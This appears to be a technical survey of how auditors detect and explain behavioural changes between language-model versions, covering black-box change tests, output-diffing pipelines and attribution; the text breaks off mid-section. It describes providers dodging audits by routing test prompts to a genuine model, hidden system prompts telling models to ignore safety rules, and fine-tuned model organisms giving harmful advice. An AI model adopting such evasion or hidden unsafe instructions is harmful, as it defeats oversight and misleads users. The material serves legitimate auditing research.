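# Explaining behavioural changes between model versions under different levels of access

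## What counts as a change between versions, and what an investigator may see

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on large amounts of text. Developers replace these models often, and a new version may behave differently from the old one in ways nobody planned. It may refuse more requests, flatter its users more, or give worse medical advice. To explain such a change, an investigator compares the model before the change, called the reference version, with the model after it, called the updated version. The intervention is whatever turned the reference version into the updated one. How well an investigator can explain the change depends largely on what they can see. They may see only the text the model produces, or they may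 also see its weights and training records.

In August 2026 users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, noticed that it had started to swear. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*, Graham Barlow reports that ChatGPT used the f-word in a chat about an anime series, though he had written nothing stronger than "God damn". Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays a Business Insider report, gives another example, a recipe with an expletive next to the sliced green onions. The swearing began around the time OpenAI moved free users from GPT-5.5 to a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI declined to comment.

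The new model is the obvious suspect, but several other things changed at about the same time or could have:

- **Weights.** According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), free users got a new default model on 6 August and subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans got an updated one, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Default settings.** OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) shows that the same release added a slider for how much the model reasons before it answers, and a "Think" button for free users.
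- **System prompt.** This is the text of instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026), from a Russian popular-science site, points to that week's revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. There, avoiding profanity is a guideline that context or a user's history can override. A document changes nothing until the developer trains a model on it or writes it into the instructions, and outsiders do not know whether OpenAI had done either.
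- **Serving software.** Memory, caching and other code around the model also shape its replies; Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced a month of complaints about its coding tool to a default setting, a caching change and a system prompt.
- **The user's own requests.** Some Reddit users, Hi-News.ru reports, noticed the profanity only after they had used similar language themselves.

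Nobody outside OpenAI could easily separate these, because the August models had replaced the reference version, GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT. GPT-5.5 Instant had been the default only since May, when it replaced GPT-5.3 Instant and memory and personalisation features also changed, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026). In August, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" also referred to two models: the new one in ordinary chats and the July one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anyone who compared the two products under that name was therefore comparing different models.

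### Defining a behavioural shift

"It swears more" becomes a claim that someone can test once there is a measure. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the definition that the rest of this subject can build on. Let B be a measure that assigns a number to a model, such as its accuracy on a task or the percentage of requests it refuses. Then

ΔB = B(updated) − B(reference),

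and a behavioural shift has occurred if the size of ΔB, ignoring its sign, exceeds a threshold ε. The right threshold depends on the measure and on what is at stake.

Their worked example concerns a model that answers medical questions. B is the percentage of urgent cases in which it tells the user to seek immediate help. The original model does so 80% of the time, a version with extra medical training 90%, and that same version, when prompted to reason step by step, 20%. Under their threshold of 50 points, the 70-point fall counts as a change but the 10-point rise does not. The intervention that produces the fall is a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, so the definition covers changes in settings and instructions as well as changes in training.

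The threshold determines how large a change must be to matter, but a measured change of that size could still be due to chance, because investigators measure B on a limited set of prompts. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, and two of their cautions apply here. First, an investigator who tries many measures, or reuses the same data for repeated checks, will find some apparent changes by chance, which is a good reason to fix B and ε beforehand. Second, a test that presumes no violation can fail to reject that presumption but can never confirm it, so failing to find a shift does not show that there was none.

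The choice of B affects which changes an investigator sees. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports on a count of profanity in 102 models by the analyst firm Vals. Models trained after July 2026 swore more than earlier ones, but 88 of the 102 never swore, and nearly all the profanity was in the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. A measure that covered only final answers would have found almost none of it, though ChatGPT's users were complaining about final answers. The count also did not establish a cause. Runs with profanity succeeded 12% of the time, against 39% for all runs. The report's author, Connor Frank, suspects that developers now train on harder tasks, where models get stuck more often, but he says he does not fully understand the trend.

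The definition needs a value of B for each version, and studying the updated version can supply only one of them. Suppose the new ChatGPT swears in 2% of conversations about cooking. Whether that is a shift depends on how often the old one did. ChatGPT had sworn occasionally before August, mostly in emotional conversations. Similarly, an investigator may find a component that drives the profanity in the updated version, but that component may have had the same effect in the old one. Anything the intervention weakened is even harder to find, because it no longer stands out. In a medical fine-tuning experiment by Ciaperoni and colleagues, none of the eight concepts that had weakened most were among the updated model's most active ones.

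### Fine-tuning, activations and controls

Most updates that researchers study come from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to add to it, the product of two thin matrices U and V, so the updated layer uses W + UV. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 (U has eight columns and V eight rows) adjusts 65,536. LoRA also makes versions easier to compare, because the corrections are the entire difference between their weights.

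An investigator who has the difference between two versions is still far from knowing what it does. When a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and single entries seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few active "features" from a large set. In the one Ciaperoni and colleagues trained, about 1.6% of the features were active at a time. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and the labels are rough.

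Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can cause bad behaviour across unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice may start to give harmful answers about money. Researchers now induce this effect on purpose to study it. A model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour is called a model organism, a term from biology. Investigators can use one to score a method against an answer they already know. However, a strong, narrow, deliberate change may be easier to find than the mixed effects of a commercial update.

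Any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat, whatever the data. To account for this, investigators can use a placebo fine-tune, a control model trained in the same way on data without the suspected cause. If the control changes just as much, the suspected cause does not explain the change. What the placebo tests depends on its data. For a model trained on bad medical advice, a placebo trained on good medical advice tests whether the badness of the advice was responsible. A placebo trained on creative writing tests only whether the bad advice changed the model more than any fine-tuning would.

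### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe levels of access with terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can write inputs for the system and study its outputs. With white-box access, an auditor has full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how small changes to the weights would alter the output), and can fine-tune it. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between. Its most common form is access to log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens (the word fragments it processes). They also add outside-the-box access, which means information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

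When explaining a change, it helps to separate training-artifact access from the other part of outside-the-box access, deployment details. Training-artifact access covers the training data, reward records, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights that the developer saved during training). ChatGPT users lacked the deployment details in August.

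This scheme leaves out logging-only access, where the investigator has records of past use but cannot put new questions to the old version, or sometimes to either version. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of this kind on two simpler systems that predicted reoffending and healthcare coverage. They compared aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without them. Common ways of trimming and anonymising the individual records could raise error rates enough to make the assessments unreliable, even though the task was only to estimate differences between demographic groups. These systems were not language models, but conversation logs contain at least as much personal detail, and the pressure to trim them is likely to be similar.

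Different people usually hold these kinds of access:

- A **customer** has black-box access to the current version, sometimes log probabilities, and records of their own conversations.
- An **outside auditor** has what the developer grants. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation. Cen and Alur separate auditors whom the developer hires from third parties, such as journalists and regulators, who may work without its cooperation and so see less.
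- An **open-weight researcher**, who works on models that anyone can download, has white-box access, often to the versions before and after fine-tuning, but commonly lacks the original training data.
- The **developer** can have all of it, provided that it kept the records.

Measuring ΔB requires access to both versions, however deep the access to either one. Querying both through a plain text interface is enough. An investigator who has all of the new model's weights but no access to the old model cannot measure ΔB or tell which of the structures they find are new. The old model is often the harder one to access, because providers retire models on their own schedule.

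The levels can be ranked from weakest to strongest only within access to the trained model, where anyone with the weights can compute log probabilities and anyone with log probabilities can also read the text. Across other kinds of access, the ranking fails, and Cen and Alur conclude that "no form of access is uniformly better than its alternatives". An investigator with the weights typically has no training data. An investigator with training data but no model cannot work out how the model behaves, because the same data can yield many different models depending on the settings, the architecture and the starting weights. Still, records of training can reveal what no amount of querying would. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017 one formula behind Facebook's news feed weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes, which amplified emotional posts. Facebook did not detect the problem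 until 2019, but an auditor who had seen the formula would have had a candidate cause from the start.

Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access is insufficient for audits, partly because an auditor cannot then study a model apart from the filters around it, and partly because explanations drawn from outputs alone are often unreliable. Cen and Alur hold that black-box access is the minimum for any meaningful audit, since only evidence from the trained model is certain to concern the system in question. Both positions can be right, because querying the two versions of a model can do much to show that behaviour changed but is often not enough to explain why.

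### Four claims

An explanation of a change can contain four claims, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

The first claim is that behaviour changed, meaning that ΔB exceeds the threshold on a stated measure. The second is about where in the model the change sits, for instance in a few late layers. The third is about the mechanism, the internal process that now produces the behaviour. To support it, an investigator has to alter the suspected part and show that the behaviour changes as a result, because a part may differ between versions without influencing the output. The fourth is about what caused the change, such as a batch of training examples, a reward that favoured wrong answers or a new line in the system prompt.

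An investigator can find the cause of a behavioural change and its mechanism inside the model in either order. A developer can undo a change to a prompt, see the old behaviour return and identify the cause without looking inside the model. A researcher may trace the behaviour to a single layer without knowing which data produced it.

The first claim may be enough for a customer who only has to decide whether to keep using a product. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that evaluation alone cannot anticipate the next shift or direct a repair, so a model may pass an audit and fail after a minor update. This argument matters more to developers and regulators than to customers, and its strength depends on whether explanations help predict later shifts, which is still mostly unproven.

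### Ten requirements for an explanation

Ciaperoni and colleagues also set out ten properties that a good comparative explanation should have. They offer these as guiding principles and don't require any single method to satisfy them all. They judge which properties an explanation can still have when the investigator has only black-box access.

| | Requirement | What it asks for | With black-box access |
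|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Aligned measurement | The same prompts, settings and tests for both versions | Achievable |
| D2 | Localisation | The place where the relevant change sits | Weaker: types of input or context in place of layers |
| D3 | Contrastive relevance | Differences that accompany the shift and are absent when behaviour is stable | Achievable, but coarser |
| D4 | Robustness | The same finding under paraphrased prompts and repeated training | Achievable |
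| D5 | Specificity | Effects of this intervention, apart from general drift | Needs a placebo fine-tune |
| D6 | Causal verifiability | A hypothesis that an experiment could refute | Weaker: experiments on prompts and context only |
| D7 | Operability | A lever that reverses the shift with little other damage | Weaker: system prompts, routing, guardrails |
| D8 | Onset | The point in training at which the explanatory factor first appears | Needs intermediate checkpoints |
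| D9 | Traceability | A link from each claim to its data, prompts and settings | Partial: training records come from the provider |
| D10 | Clarity | Plain wording that separates correlation from causal evidence | Achievable |

Only D2, D6 and D7 are much harder to meet without access to the model's internals. D5, D8 and D9 depend on extra models or records, so a provider could partly meet them without releasing the updated model's weights, by letting investigators query a placebo model or a few saved checkpoints.

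The last column also depends on both versions still answering queries. In August 2026, ChatGPT's users could not query both, and D1 was already unavailable to them. A user with saved conversations could compare them with new ones, but the requests would differ, and any difference in the replies might come from the difference in requests.

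## Testing from outside whether the model has changed

In 2023 outsiders could still query the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI offered dated copies called snapshots. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent both versions of each model the same questions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. In the first version of their study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. The share of its programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse.

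Both figures depended heavily on the choice of measure. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports that every number in the prime test was prime. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither could do the task. Chen and colleagues added 500 composites in a revision of their paper and still found a large drop in accuracy, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The difference between the two sets of composites probably explains the disagreement. The critics used products of two primes above 30, which are hard to tell from primes. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even.

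The decline in coding came from formatting. The June version put triple quotes around its code, which look tidy in a chat window but stop the program from running. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. So ΔB is −42 points if B counts raw output and +18 points if B counts cleaned output. The critics argued more broadly that a model can keep a capability but stop displaying it in response to a given prompt. Even so, developers whose software ran the raw output found that it broke.

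Chen and colleagues also checked how often the same version gave different answers when run twice. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. Two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June, so chance alone could not explain the change. Few studies make even this check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies of changing behaviour and finds that none states the resolution of its measurement.

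### How many prompts a comparison needs

The number of prompts largely determines how small a change an investigator can detect. Suppose the reference version refuses 10% of some type of request, and the investigator wants to be able to notice a rise to 15%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). The standard approximation for the number of prompts per version is

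n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15, this gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 prompts per version. The prompts have to be independent: asking one question 680 times only shows how the model answers that question. Smaller differences quickly become expensive, and telling 10% from 12.5% takes about 2,500 prompts per version.

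By this formula, the evidence for some of the smaller changes in the 2023 study is weak. GPT-3.5 went from answering 2% of sensitive questions to 8%. Detecting a change of that size reliably takes about 200 questions per version, and Chen and colleagues had 100. They sent both versions the same questions, which can reduce the number needed somewhat because differences in difficulty between questions partly cancel out.

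### Comparing all the text at once

Often the investigator doesn't know which behaviour to measure and first wants to know whether the model has changed. The model's name is not a reliable way to tell. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access through an API, an interface through which other programs send requests. One of them, DeepSeek, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024. All nine offer dated or versioned names, but only two publish a list of which snapshot each general name currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they reach is the one described in its safety documents.

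Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed the question as a two-sample test. The investigator collects replies from two endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model), or from one endpoint at two times. The test tries to reject the null hypothesis that the two distributions of replies, P and Q, are equal on the chosen prompts.

The test needs a way to measure how far apart two piles of text are. Gao and colleagues score the similarity k of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. They then compute a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

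MMD = (average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q).

If both endpoints serve the same model, replies from different endpoints are as similar as replies from the same endpoint, and the MMD is close to zero. A permutation test can determine whether the observed MMD is too large to be due to chance. The investigator pools all the replies, shuffles them into two random groups, recomputes the MMD and repeats this many times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the observed one. If it is below 0.05, the investigator rejects the null hypothesis.

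In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes that included watermarking and quantization (storing weights at lower precision to save money). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. MMD was only a moderate guide to performance. Differences in MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in differences in coding accuracy, and some pairs of endpoints with similar accuracy produced very different text.

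Later results were less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports power below 0.2 for smaller quantized models, and usually close to 0.05, the false-alarm rate of a test at the 5% level.

### Providers who try to avoid detection

A provider who secretly serves a cheaper model could try to avoid detection by recognising odd-looking test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model, or by using the cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* for this situation. They send the provider ordinary user questions, each only once, so the test looks like normal traffic.

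The investigator runs a genuine copy of the model on their own computer and generates 100 replies to each question. To measure how unexpected each reply's tokens are, they find each token's rank in the genuine model's list of likely next tokens and average the logarithms of those ranks. They score the provider's single reply the same way and find where it falls among the 100. If the provider serves the same model, that position is equally likely to be anywhere from bottom to top, so over 100 questions the positions should spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of uniformity, detects clustering.

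Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's statistical power over every fraction of substituted requests, from none to all. For Google's Gemma model quantized to 4 bits, their test scored 0.392 and the MMD test scored 0.214. Hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with scores of 0.858 to 0.895. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. Zhu and colleagues also found that one provider dropped the space at the start of every reply, which made the MMD test flag it every time. After they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

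The rank test needs only text from the provider, but it requires the weights of the reference version, so it can't be used on closed models such as GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues have not tested it against a provider that knows exactly how the test works.

### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return log probabilities along with the text, and these carry much more information per request. A small change in the weights may leave the chosen word the same but still shift its probability from 0.62 to 0.60. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a very cheap test on this:

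1. The investigator sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. They repeat the request N times for each version. Repetition is necessary because identical requests give slightly different numbers, depending on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the time.
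3. If a token appears in some lists but is missing from another, they give it the lowest log probability in the list that lacks it.
4. They average each token's log probability over the N requests, separately for each version.
5. They take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ(reference) − āᵢ(updated)|

6. They run a permutation test, as before, with S in place of the MMD.

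For example, if two tokens average −0.5 and −1.2 in the old version and −0.7 and −1.1 in the new one, S is (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15. The shuffles show whether 0.15 is more than the usual fluctuation.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 slightly altered copies of an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some weights. They applied it to five models and rated each method by AUC, the probability that a changed pair gets a higher score than an unchanged pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The costs are for a year of hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

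| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap a lot, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its price. It was also better at finding very small changes, including a single step of fine-tuning.

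All three methods struggled with LoRA, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to its small weight updates. After one training step on a small Qwen model, full fine-tuning had moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as LoRA. They trained at a very low learning rate, which may make LoRA look harder to detect than it usually is. Zhu and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher, and their rank test detected LoRA fine-tuning within the first pass through the data.

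Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They could not confirm the suspected changes because, of the four providers they contacted, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities, which also limits where the method can be used.

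### Cheap tests that need only text

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, the same group (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for log probabilities. They look for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, most prompts give the same first token every time. On a tied prompt, tiny fluctuations in the computation determine which token is picked, so the answer varies. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that one answer dominates.

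To find such prompts, the investigator sends many short random inputs three times each and keeps those that get different answers. This worked on about 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. On an enlarged TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best text-only alternative reached 0.61 at that price. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 live endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes occurred when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

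Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested 16 models, including GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models. They asked each model to pick from short lists of items such as letters, numbers or colours, because each model tends to choose some options more than others. Averaged over repeated audits, the answers to five such questions, asked 50 times each, distinguished the claimed model from the one actually responding in all 240 pairings of different models. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they calculated. If the investigator has also recorded other models' typical answers, the method can estimate which model is responding.

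### What an alarm leaves open

A monitor that checks every hour at the 5% level would raise about 440 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. In their study of live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues guarded against this by reporting a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. With stricter thresholds, a monitor detects changes later and misses small ones.

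*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a betting scheme to allow repeated checks. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, prompt after prompt, that the two versions' scores on some behaviour will differ. If the scores differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The investigator can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as the gambler has $20. Richter and colleagues tried this on toxic language in models whose safety training they had deliberately removed. For Llama 3, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs, after at most 2,000 prompts, even for the altered version closest to the original.

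Their test measures a behaviour that the investigator has chosen, and its tolerance plays the same role as the threshold ε. The cheaper methods are not tied to a chosen behaviour. A shift in the log probabilities after "x" is evidence that something in the served system changed, but it does not show whether the model now refuses more requests or gives worse medical advice. At one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the returned tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it turned tokens into text.

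The cause of a detected change is just as uncertain. New weights, a new system prompt, different routing or different hardware can all produce a positive result, and so can faults like the infrastructure bugs that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. Miao and colleagues found that changing the settings alone could make their test reject a model that was still the same, and that some models were much more sensitive to this than others. They state that their test cannot determine the source of a difference.

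An investigator can use a small test to detect a change and then run a larger study of the behaviour that matters, but by then the old version may be gone. Stored replies can replace it, but only for prompts that someone sent beforehand. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that compares live endpoints with a stored baseline every few hours and records when they change. Someone with only that record could date the change to within a few hours. To find out whether the model's medical advice had also changed, they would need several hundred medical answers from before that date.

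## Describing and explaining the change from outputs

An investigator who can still query both versions can try to describe a change as well as detect it. Nobody can carefully read thousands of pairs of answers, so *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to compare them. GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts with both models' answers and proposes axes on which the answers differ, such as "formal to friendly". Two other models then judge which answer in each pair is higher on each axis. They judge every pair in both orders, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie. The system drops axes on which the judges disagree or which hardly separate the models, then looks for new ones in the pairs where it still cannot tell the two models' answers apart.

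On real conversations with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, the resulting axes could be used to identify which model had written which answer 80% of the time. Dunlap and colleagues also compared their system's findings with the differences that 200 people had listed between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. The system found most of the same differences, but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it sticks to the literal question, probably because GPT-4o, which the system used, had the same weaknesses. An investigator who uses one model to read another's answers risks missing changes for the same reason with every update.

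Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, built a similar pipeline and used it to compare models before and after an update:

1. They sent both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept one answer from each.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between the two answers to each prompt.
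3. They replaced the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" would end up together, and clustered the descriptions by meaning.
4. Gemini summarised each cluster as one hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
5. They assigned the hypothesis to whichever model most of the descriptions in the cluster pointed to, and discarded clusters in which that majority was below 65%.
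6. A judge model, which did not know which version the hypothesis named, decided for each pair whether the behaviour was stronger in one answer, in the other or in neither. It did this first on the original prompts, to remove unsupported hypotheses, and then on 500 new ones.

The new prompts are essential, because a language model that is asked for differences will nearly always supply some. Kempf and colleagues score each hypothesis on them with two numbers:

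frequency = (pairs in which the judge picks one answer) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs in which it picks the version the hypothesis names) / (pairs in which it picks one answer)

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, equal to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Suppose one hypothesis applies to 10% of pairs and is always right, while another applies to all pairs and is right 55% of the time. Both score 0.1, even though the first describes a rare but reliable difference that could be a serious safety problem, while the second is barely better than chance.

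### Using a separate model as the reader

Sparse autoencoders normally require access to the activations of the model under study. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoid this by passing the model's text through a different model, the reader. Their reader is Llama 3.3 70B, which has open weights and a ready-made autoencoder with about 65,000 features. For each answer, they record which features activate anywhere in it. They then calculate the difference in how often each feature occurs in the two models' answers. A language model relabels the features with the largest differences and summarises them as hypotheses.

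The features therefore describe the text and give no information about the internals of the model that wrote it. This approach saves computation because pipelines that used only language models needed two to eight times as many tokens, and because an investigator can reuse the reader's results when a third version appears.

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. Each generation mentioned trade-offs more often than the last, and from GPT-4.1 onwards the models began to end their responses with personalised offers to continue. The results also suggested that newer models more often treat objects as people in role-play. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 185 role-play prompts, and GPT-5 treated objects as people almost every time.

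When Kempf and colleagues adapted this method, they gave the reader the prompt as well as the answers, whereas Jiang and colleagues had given only the answers. The prompt matters because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend.

### What the two pipelines found

Kempf and colleagues ran both pipelines on three pairs of models. Two of the updated versions were model organisms: a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. The third pair consisted of the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview of its successor. These are some of the hypotheses about the Qwen and Gemini updates:

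| Updated version | Hypothesis | Pipeline | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 3.4% | 100% |
| Qwen | Gives potentially harmful advice as a simple or overconfident solution | Reader | 17.2% | 96.5% |
| Qwen | Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen | Makes up facts | Language model | 39.1% | 71.3% |
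| Gemini | Uses tables to organise information | Language model | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters, as in tables | Reader | 9.2% | 95.7% |
| Gemini | Uses clear headings and sections | Language model | 87.4% | 70.0% |

Both pipelines found the harmful advice, although few of the prompts were about money. The 3.4% is 17 of the 500 new prompts. Only the language-model pipeline reported that the answers had become shorter. A direct count confirmed that their average length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68.

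For Gemini, both pipelines found changes that Google had not documented. To check the results without relying on a language model's judgement, Kempf and colleagues then searched the answers for the symbols that mark tables and formulas. The share of answers with Markdown tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

Overall the two pipelines did about equally well. The language-model pipeline tended to describe a behaviour, while the reader tended to pick out the symbols or words it consisted of. Their hypotheses about the Gemini update were 63% and 72% accurate on average, compared with over 87% for both pipelines on the model organisms. Ordinary updates are probably harder to describe than deliberate fine-tuning.

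Neither pipeline detected that the Gemma model assumed its user was a woman. Both correctly reported that the model's answers had become shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive, but these changes were a side effect of the fine-tuning.

### Which part of the prompt matters

A description such as "gives urgent advice less often" leaves open what in the prompt sets off the new behaviour. Feature attribution addresses this by removing one part of the input at a time and measuring how much a score f changes. In *Delta-Audit* (2025), Hemmat and Fatemi apply it to two versions and subtract:

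φⱼ = f(full input) − f(input with part j replaced by a neutral value)

Δφⱼ = φⱼ(updated) − φⱼ(reference)

Suppose a user writes, "I am a nurse. My father has chest pain. What should he do?" Let f be the percentage of answers that advise immediate help. In the reference version, f is 80% for the full prompt and 75% without the first sentence, so that sentence contributes +5 points. In the updated version, the figures are 40% and 78%, so the sentence contributes −38 points. The difference, Δφ, is −43 points, slightly more than the 40-point fall in f for the full prompt. Without the sentence about being a nurse, the two versions advise immediate help at almost the same rate. This calculation needs only the models' text outputs, but estimating each percentage requires many sampled answers.

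Hemmat and Fatemi tested the method on 45 pairs of small classifiers for tables and images of digits, but not on language models. When an update changed the implementation but not the predictions, such as a different search procedure that found the same nearest neighbours, the differences were zero, as expected. Larger updates gave mixed results. For random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees), the size of the attribution changes correlated well with the size of the output changes, at 0.81 on average. But the attribution changes averaged 36.2 in total size, and their sum differed from the actual change in output by 29.6 on average. Hemmat and Fatemi treat such a gap as a warning that removing features one at a time may be unreliable, because features can interact. The problem is likely to be at least as bad for prompts, because their words depend heavily on each other.

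Deleting part of a prompt can also leave something no user would write. A counterfactual prompt replaces one feature with a plausible alternative and keeps the rest as similar as possible. The investigator gives both forms to both versions and computes

[B(updated, with) − B(updated, without)] − [B(reference, with) − B(reference, without)].

If the result is well above what chance would produce, the update changed how the model responds to that feature. This is a causal claim because the investigator set the feature rather than just observing it. In Ciaperoni and colleagues' medical example, the instruction to reason step by step is a change of this kind.

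Jiang and colleagues used such prompts to investigate an odd habit of Tulu 3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. In a sample of its training data, answers to mathematical prompts often included "I hope it is correct". From the data, they identified five features of the prompt that might trigger the phrase, then wrote new prompts that varied them. Tulu 3 used the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, even in some coding problems. It used the phrase less when a problem had a single part and no character. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used it. Tulu 3 was trained from the same base model as that chat version, not from the chat version itself, so the comparison is suggestive, but the effect of the prompts on Tulu 3 is clear.

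Experiments like this establish which inputs produce a behaviour but not how the model produces it, since very different internal mechanisms could respond to the same features.

### Comparing next-token scores

At each step, a language model calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total of the results. An investigator who can see all the logits from both versions can notice changes that rarely appear in the generated text.

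Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the suspected change:

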